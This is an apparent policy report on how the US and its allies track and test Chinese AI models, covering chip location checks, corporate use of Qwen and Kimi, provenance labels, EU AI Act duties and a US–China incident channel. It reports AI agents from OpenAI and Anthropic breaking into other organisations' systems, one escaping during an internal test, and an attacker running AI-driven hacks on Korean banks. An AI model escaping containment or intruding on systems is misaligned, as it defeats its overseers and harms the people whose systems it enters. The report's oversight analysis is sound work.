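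Southeast Asian governments have a broader complaint about trade. The November rule could "snuff out the region's data centre boom", according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Singapore's government replied that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls, a threat that won't make their officials more willing to help American investigators.

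Strict rules could also reduce what Washington can see. Huang argues in his written evidence that the United States benefits when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but he has a point about records. If a Malaysian data centre switches from Nvidia to Huawei, American officials lose both the sales record and the power to demand a report. Huawei does not yet make enough chips for many foreign buyers to switch, so for now Washington can ask more of them than it could if they had a good alternative.

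### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would show whether a chip is still in the country it was exported to. In the remote version, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China, which is roughly twice as far.

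A slow answer proves less, because the network may be busy, but it gives an inspector a reason to visit. The method also depends on keeping the key secret, and Scher and Thiergart say chips probably need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on the method.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips within a year of the act's passage (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could choose remote checks or only periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that audits should be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are. In November Congress was considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

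The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Still, Nvidia already offers a tool for detecting smuggling, so it will find it hard to argue that location checks are impossible. The cost and reliability of the checks are more open to dispute, since nobody has run them on millions of chips.

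Buyers may also worry that a chip that reports its location could report other information. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A timing check can be designed to reveal only a rough location, which should satisfy most commercial customers. A foreign defence ministry might still refuse to install the chips.

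The checks would not count Chinese chips, and they would probably miss many of the American chips that smugglers have already taken into China. They also would not identify who is using a chip. A chip can stay in the Malaysian data centre named on its licence and still train a model for a developer in Beijing, and only the cloud provider's records would show this.

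## Chinese models running inside U.S. companies

Chip and cloud records can help officials estimate what a Chinese developer can train, but they don't show where people use the finished model. Use of open-weight models is hard to trace even inside the United States. From April to November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how American companies use Chinese models.

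### What three companies told Congress

The committees began with letters to Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb had said publicly that it used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. In July the committees added DoorDash, the food delivery company. They obtained documents, written answers and records of the companies' own model evaluations, and received classified briefings.

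Their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the companies disclosed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

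Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name. The public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer worked it out.

The committees conclude that American companies use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The three cases are better evidence that the use is hard to track than that it is widespread. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere because they already had reports about the two companies, so the cases can't show how common the practice is.

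DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. These answers also weaken the committees' comparison to Huawei, whose equipment took years to remove from American phone networks.

### Why nobody has a full count

Suppose a software company in Ohio downloads Alibaba's Qwen model, trains it further on its own customer records, renames it HelpDesk 3 and sells it to hospitals. Alibaba doesn't learn what the company did with it. The hospitals see only the new name, and no federal agency receives a report.

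Payments would not show which model a company runs either. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. At the minimum of $5,000 each, DoorDash's 25 model families would cost $125,000 to run, which would pay for computing rather than the models themselves.

Outsiders can still count some things:

| Evidence | Who has it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
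| Downloads | Sites that share models | How much people use each copy, and copies passed on privately |
| Published derivatives (altered versions) | The same sites | Versions that companies keep private or rename |
| API traffic | Developers, hosts and resellers | Models on a company's own servers |
| Cloud catalogues | Anyone who looks | Which customers use each model |
| Commercial licences | The developer and the company that signs | Everyone who doesn't need to sign |

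Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But downloads don't measure how much a model is used. A student who tries Qwen once and deletes it may add as much to the count as Airbnb, whose assistant handles about 29 million exchanges a year at its current rate. An automated system that downloads the same file every time it starts can be counted many times.

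The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted more than 100,000 published derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. The count covers altered versions of the model that people shared, so it would not include HelpDesk 3.

The committees' April announcement also cites a reported rise in Chinese models' share of global AI workloads, from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Nobody records all the world's AI work, so the figure must come from a sample. If the sample consists of API traffic, it leaves out companies that run the models themselves.

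Cloud catalogues list the models on offer but often include little about their safety. When Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek R1, it said it had tested the model. Just Security calls this the only public claim by a major provider to have specifically tested a Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, and that it leaves the testing to the customer.

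### What Kimi K3's licence would tell Moonshot

Moonshot may soon know more than Washington about some of these hosts. The $20 million threshold in Kimi K3's licence applies to a host's total revenue, so a large cloud provider would have to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot even if it earned almost nothing from K3.

Moonshot would learn which large American companies host K3. The licence does not specify the terms of the agreement, so Moonshot could also ask these companies how many requests K3 receives, or charge them according to use. The companies' customers might never see those terms.

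The clause would reveal much less about companies that use K3 without selling access to it, as Airbnb does with Qwen. Small hosts would not have to sign. Some larger ones might ignore the rule, and Moonshot would then have to find out they were using K3 and enforce its licence abroad.

The U.S. government has no automatic right to a copy of these agreements. It could ask the American hosts for them, and Congress could require hosts to report them. That would take little effort, because each host would already have the document.

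### Military users and criminals abroad

Congress can't expect companies outside the United States to answer its letters, so investigators depend on traces that users leave. The committees found such traces in the Chinese military's purchasing documents. IANS reports that a July tender specified DeepSeek for a centre where the People's Liberation Army would train for cyber operations. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Models on such a network send no traffic that an American company could count, so purchasing documents may be the only public sign of their use.

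Published tenders don't show which AI models criminals use. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into South Korean banks and other financial firms. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the regulator's count as of 14 October. The stolen data included names, contact details and national identity numbers.

The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that searches networks for weaknesses. ARTEX contains no language model of its own, so each user connects it to one. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, explains how the security firm CrowdStrike found out which models the attacker had chosen:

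1. CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single internet address. The server there was running ARTEX and had an unprotected folder containing instructions in Chinese for an AI model.
2. The instructions mentioned another address, in Hong Kong. Unprotected folders on that server held ARTEX's settings and records of the attacker's sessions in Claude Code.
3. From this material CrowdStrike identified DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as ARTEX's main model. The attacker had also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, in some Claude Code sessions, since that tool can run on other companies' models.

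CrowdStrike could do this because the attacker had been careless. Investigators learned much less from network traffic. Police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but most served to hide the attacker's real traces, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

The attacker's identity remained uncertain even with the files. The attacker had asked Claude Code to write a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but had earlier entered a birth date that would make the person 19. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker.

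The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). The reseller may therefore have logs of the requests, and DeepSeek may too, though Korean police would need help to get them. If the attacker had run a downloaded model on a private computer, no company would have had logs.

The breaches, which the House chairmen call an early warning about Chinese models, are a clearer warning about AI-assisted hacking in general, since the attacker also used Grok and asked Claude where to sell the stolen data. The banks' weak defences also contributed to the breaches. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

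Attackers can also switch models easily. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated someone who had used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without further instructions. The same person had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, and could have switched to one of them if DeepSeek had blocked the account.

### Disclosing where a model came from

In the November report, under the heading "Know What Is Running", the committees propose a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product. A hospital that bought HelpDesk 3 could then see that the product was built on Qwen. If researchers later found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, the hospital would know to check its own system.

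The list's accuracy depends on the suppliers' knowledge and honesty. The Ohio company might have bought the model from another firm that had renamed it. Each company in the chain would have to pass on what it knew.

A technical check could catch some false entries. A computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint from a file of weights, and identical files have the same fingerprint. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint completely, so this method finds only exact copies. Comparing an altered model's weights directly with Qwen's is a better test, because further training often changes most weights only slightly. An inspector would need access to both files, which an ordinary customer of a product like Composer 2 doesn't have.

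The standard would also have to define a Chinese model. HelpDesk 3 would be easy to classify because its weights came from Alibaba. The small models that DeepSeek made by training Meta's weights on answers from R1 are harder, because the original weights are American and much of the later training is Chinese. If the standard required only the developer's nationality, two companies could describe the same model differently, so it should require both the source of the weights and who trained them further.

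Small experiments need an exemption, or companies would spend a lot of time documenting models they tried for an afternoon. DoorDash's $5,000 cut-off is a reasonable example, but a model that controls a power station matters more than one that writes restaurant descriptions, even if it costs less. A rule could exempt models below a spending limit unless they are used for something on a list of sensitive uses.

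The hospital could still use a label when it heard about a flaw, so Just Security goes a little too far in arguing that labels would be meaningless without strong public evaluations. But a label that says only "Chinese" wouldn't help the hospital judge whether the model is safe for its purpose. The government would also learn nothing from lists that companies gave only to their customers, so Congress would have to let an agency inspect the lists or require companies to file them for the most sensitive uses.

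### Rules for federal purchases

The government has the most influence over companies that sell to it. The committees would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. They would also bar the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

Congress already had similar proposals before it. In 2025 the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. Any such ban needs a workable exception for CAISI, which has to run Chinese models to test them.

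A ban on "contract work" could apply widely. A programmer at a defense contractor who used Composer 2 would be using a model built on Moonshot's weights, perhaps without knowing it. The contractor can't reliably obey the ban until its suppliers disclose what their products contain. Representative Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed tying Defense Department contracts to an AI bill of materials, which would give suppliers a strong reason to find out what is in their products.

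NIST could write a standard for recording a model's origin without a new law, though it could not make companies follow it. Just Security cites NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which began as voluntary advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. The new standard could spread in the same way. Officials would then learn much about contractors but very little about companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, whose main business is with the public.

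### Commerce's power over foreign technology

The Commerce Department can use its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme to restrict the technology those companies get from foreign adversaries. The department has used this power in two ways that could apply to AI models.

In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Commerce considered the risk unacceptable however well the software worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and antivirus software has deep access to a user's computer. Commerce could ban a Chinese developer's models on similar grounds, and Just Security suggests basing the decision on the developer's ties to China's security services.

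The comparison with Kaspersky is weaker for a downloaded model than for a Chinese API. Antivirus software needs updates from its maker to recognise new threats, so cutting off the maker soon makes it much less useful. Kimi K3 running on an American server needs no updates from Moonshot and need not send it any data. The remaining danger is something already in the weights, such as a backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code. Tests can provide at least some evidence of such problems.

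In January 2025 Commerce took a broader approach to internet-connected cars, prohibiting a defined category of vehicle technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For AI, Commerce could restrict Chinese models in particular uses, such as controlling a water plant, and allow them in others. Just Security proposes using test results to decide which models, developers and uses to cover. Such a rule would not need an amendment each time a new Chinese developer appeared, but it would require regular tests, and CAISI has published too few so far.

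### Why companies want these models

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". He would benefit, since many of those models run on Nvidia's chips, but companies have good reasons to agree with him. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of benchmarks in January 2026, at a quarter of the price. A company can also adapt an open model to its own data and run it on American servers. The House committees accept that running it there greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

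China's state-owned China Daily argues in *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) that open models keep AI from remaining in the hands of a few technology giants. The House chairmen partly agree. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that companies may want an alternative to a small number of closed providers. The month before, customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had lost access overnight when the Commerce Department restricted the model. A company that runs a copy of Qwen on its own server can't be cut off in that way.

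American open models would offer the same independence, and the committees want the government to support them. But the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees cite, so companies that switched today might get worse performance.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is less willing to leave the choice to companies. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says that companies and utilities will ignore security to cut costs. This worry is fair for a utility, because its customers would bear much of the harm from an attack and usually can't choose another supplier. It is less persuasive for a delivery company that uses a Chinese model for restaurant descriptions.

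A ban would not remove the copies that companies and criminals already have. ARTEX's developer had the same problem on a smaller scale. After the Korean breaches, he stopped publishing the program and took down its page, but modified versions remained available. The government could punish an American company that kept using a banned model, if it could find out, but an attacker abroad would have little reason to stop.

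A ban on hosting could make the use of Chinese models harder to see. Some customers of American cloud companies would stop using Kimi K3, but others might run private copies, and officials could no longer find out how much people use the model by asking a few large hosts. The Commerce Department could first require those hosts to report each Chinese model they offer, its total traffic and any customers in critical infrastructure, so that it would know which uses a restriction would affect before imposing one.

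## Developers and government testers in allied countries

All five companies with announced CAISI testing agreements are American, so the agreements leave out developers in allied countries as well as Chinese ones. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, both prominent developers of general-purpose models, have not announced agreements to give CAISI their unreleased models.

### Mistral and Cohere

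Cohere announced partnerships with the Canadian and British governments in June 2025. It said it would collaborate on research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The British agreement includes work with the UK AISI on AI security standards, according to Plushcap's summary, *Cohere partners with Canada and UK governments on secure AI*. An institute can do either kind of work without receiving an unreleased model.

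Cohere's later deals with the Canadian government are about using its products. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes a non-binding memorandum on AI in public services. In February 2026, Ottawa bought access to Cohere's main model for an assistant meant for all public servants, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*. Canada is therefore Cohere's customer and promoter as well as a possible tester. The same $2.4 billion package in Canada's 2024 budget covered computing infrastructure, AI adoption programmes and the launch of the safety institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

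Mistral's closest known government partner is the French military. In March 2025 Mistral signed a pact with the Ministry of the Armed Forces that laid the groundwork for "collaboration and testing", according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. A three-year agreement in December 2025 lets the forces run Mistral's models on their own premises (Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026)). The ministry can therefore study those models closely, but it may mainly test whether they summarise reports well, which is weak evidence of whether they could help someone build a weapon. There is no public sign that Mistral gives unreleased models to CAISI, the UK AISI or INESIA, France's civilian testing institute.

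CAISI may have little reason to ask Mistral and Cohere for early access to their models. Its remit focuses on American and "adversary" systems, and theirs are neither. Both companies also trail the American leaders, so early access would give less warning of new dangers. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and CAISI can download those without asking.

The UK AISI helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, which shows that a government can get early access to a foreign company's model. An agreement between CAISI and Mistral would give the U.S. government similar access, without the obstacles of the Entity List or a need for Beijing's permission. Cohere's safety framework (2025) already provides for vulnerability testing by third parties, so adding a government tester would be a small change. Washington could probably get agreements with Mistral and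 Cohere if it wanted them, which is not true of Moonshot or Zhipu.

### What the International Network exchanges

Government testers in allied countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

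The members mainly exchange methods, through meetings, joint exercises and written guidance. In 2026 they completed their first best-practice document, on how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document builds on guidance from NIST, so American methods already influence what the other members do. CAISI has said it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

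Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not give one member access to models that another holds under a confidential agreement. If OpenAI lets CAISI test an unreleased model, Japan's institute does not get access to it as a result. In the network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They used old benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy, because they wanted to learn how to test together (Singapore AISI, *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). The second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

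### The joint test of AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested models working as agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, all the members except the United States.

Singapore led one half of the testing, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. They used two other models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and speakers of each language checked the judgments.

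The agents did badly, behaving safely in about 40% of cases in English. One model reached about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. An earlier exercise had produced pass rates of up to about 99%, but it tested conversation and used different models. The automatic judges were also unreliable, disagreeing with the human checkers 23% and 28% of the time. They were too lenient in most languages, so an institute that relied on one would probably have reported that its agents were safer than they were.

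In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. When they doubled the limit on the text a model could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens per attempt, the models solved almost no extra tasks. Raising the randomness of the answers made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. The test computers had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so some scores may have been too low. Because of differences in settings and faults like these, two governments could easily get different results for the same Chinese model and argue about the model instead of checking their settings.

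The published results do not name the models, so they cannot help a company choose between Qwen and Llama. Anonymity suits an exercise about methods, but a warning about a particular model, such as Kimi K3, must name the model to be useful.

### What EU law requires of a Chinese developer

The EU can require developers to provide information that CAISI can only request. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Before doing so, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

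The duties depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties, to which the table adds the rules on representatives and systemic risk:

| Duty | Open model, no systemic risk | Closed model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
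|---|---|---|---|
| Give the AI Office documents on training, testing and results when it asks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

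DeepSeek's V3, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall in the first column unless the Commission decided otherwise. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would fall in the last column, even if its developer gave the weights away.

A model counts as open only if its weights are public and its licence lets people freely use, modify and distribute it. Moonshot's extra conditions for large hosts of Kimi K3 would make it hard for the company to claim the exemption, whatever the model's size.

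Officials could learn about a model unusually early through the duty to notify. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk criteria, or before training starts if it can foresee that the model will meet them, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. CAISI's announced agreements include no such duty. If Alibaba planned a very large Qwen model for Europe and obeyed the law, the Commission would know about the training run before any satellite analyst could tell what the data centre was doing.

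The Commission can also ask for any further information it needs to check that a company is complying (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including source code. It can ultimately order a company to withdraw a model from the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

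The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Zhipu, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, the maximum would be €15 million, well over a tenth of that revenue. But collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and an order to withdraw a model would not affect copies already downloaded. The threat is stronger against a developer like Alibaba, which has a European business to protect.

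### The first information requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

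The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not say which AI developers received the EU's requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) says they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not published a full list. Chinese developers may have received requests, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

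In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Huxiu explains that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. A Chinese developer could use the same argument to keep the AI Office from examining a private model.

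So far the EU has mostly talked to companies. The European Commission calls technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Christoph warns that the unit supervising systemic-risk models is small, and cites a recommendation that the EU build up to at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough specialists, the AI Office could collect a detailed technical file from Alibaba and be unable to tell whether it was accurate.

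Chinese companies have been cautious about European rules. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed a separate, voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content. According to 张颖 (2026) in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, no major Chinese model developer signed, and the only Chinese company singled out among the signatories was the computer maker Lenovo. Chinese developers that commit to Europe also risk trouble at home if Beijing restricts the export of advanced model weights.

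### Whether Washington could see the EU's files

The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*, paragraph 5). There is no public sign of such an arrangement with the United States for these files.

Even with a confidentiality arrangement, CAISI might not qualify to receive confidential information from European officials. It cannot license or block a model, so a developer's lawyer could argue that it is not a "regulatory authority". The Bureau of Industry and Security clearly is one, but Chinese developers would object far more strongly if their training records went to the office that enforces American export controls. Article 78 also requires European officials to request only what they strictly need and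 to delete it when they no longer need it, which would make it hard to build a permanent archive for American analysts.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to an authority. The distinction matters here because CAISI could learn from a Chinese company's documents without publishing them. The two governments could start by sharing less sensitive information, such as the AI Office's conclusion that a model can attack well-defended networks, without sharing the developer's trade secrets. Article 78 does not prevent the authorities from issuing warnings.

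American officials can read the training-data summaries without any arrangement, because developers must publish them even for open models. If Moonshot's summary named the models whose answers the company had trained on, that would bear directly on the dispute over Fable 5. Many companies have published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv, so American officials have an interest in how firmly the EU enforces this requirement.

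### Standing joint tests

Just Security proposes turning the network's work on methods into regular joint assessments among close partners. It argues that Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as American protectionism. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can publish within a week. It was the UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

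The partners can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and they could divide the work by language and local knowledge. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, and a U.S. tester might not notice those distortions. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking showed that a test in one language can miss most of a model's censorship. If two institutes run the same test separately, each can also catch mistakes in the other's setup.

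Secret tests are harder to share because each additional institute that holds the questions could leak them. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material and jailbreak details. Partners could follow that advice by keeping their own questions secret and exchanging only scores.

The testers would also need American models for comparison, without the outer filters applied to ordinary customers. American developers trust the UK AISI with this special access but may not want to extend it to nine governments. A small core group could run the comparisons while the other members tested only the Chinese model.

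Just Security also proposes adding testers from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Poland already have an indirect voice through the EU, but so does France, which also has its own seat. India would add languages and a very large user base, and Israel has strong cyber expertise. Taiwan's specialists know Beijing's Mandarin propaganda particularly well, but official Taiwanese participation would make it easier for Beijing to call the results political, which the proposal is meant to prevent. Taiwan could instead use the network's methods on the same public weights and publish its results separately.

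CAISI could take the smaller step of making agreements with one country at a time, starting with the countries that have the most to contribute. Australia and Canada have agreed to exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations through their safety institutes, according to the Australian Government.

### Why allies might hesitate

Allied governments also risk losing access to U.S. models. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order covered every foreign national, whether in an allied country or in China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. British customers lost access even though Britain had helped test Fable 5.

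At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned Trump and the heads of AI companies that an American power to switch off models overnight would hurt the companies as well as their European customers, 张颖 reports. Some of those customers already use Chinese models. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its product management software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek V3. A government whose companies use these models may want to know whether they are safe, but be reluctant to sign a report that Washington will use to restrict them.

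Most allies cannot realistically build a national alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access to American models, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a joint test that found a serious flaw in one would weaken that reserve, although the countries relying on it would benefit most from knowing about the flaw.

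The partners could agree to publish their findings together and let each government decide how to respond. This would put less pressure on China than Just Security advocates, but more countries would probably join. Washington could also promise to exempt allied testing institutes from future export orders, or at least to give them advance notice. An institute that might lose access without warning cannot plan a year of joint tests, and the United States would give up little by making the promise because those testers are looking for the same dangers as CAISI.

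## The U.S.–China incident channel and proposals for mutual checks

The United States and its allies can test a published Chinese model without anyone's permission, but they may need China to tell them that an unpublished one has done something dangerous. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and hold a regular dialogue on AI. U.S. officials also want the two countries to compare their methods of testing models. Researchers from both countries have gone further and studied how each government could check that the other is keeping its promises.

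A government can use a warning from a rival it distrusts, because it can check for the problem on its own. Comparing test methods takes somewhat more trust, since a rival might use the other side's methods to build better models. Before a government limits its own developers, it will want strong evidence that the other side is keeping to the same limit.

### Official talks since 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and each side published its own account. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, who has worked as a U.S. diplomat, writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes.

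In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that by September 2026 the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry described its purpose broadly, as promoting AI development and improving AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, according to remarks quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

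U.S. and Chinese officials kept talking over the summer despite accusations. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot of distillation in July, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. At the meeting, both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

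On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. This probably made agreement easier, although chips are what China most wants to discuss. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

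### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text still calls it an AI dialogue. Washington now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a Chinese official could reasonably think it covers only the most advanced systems. The difference would matter when someone had to decide whether to report an incident.

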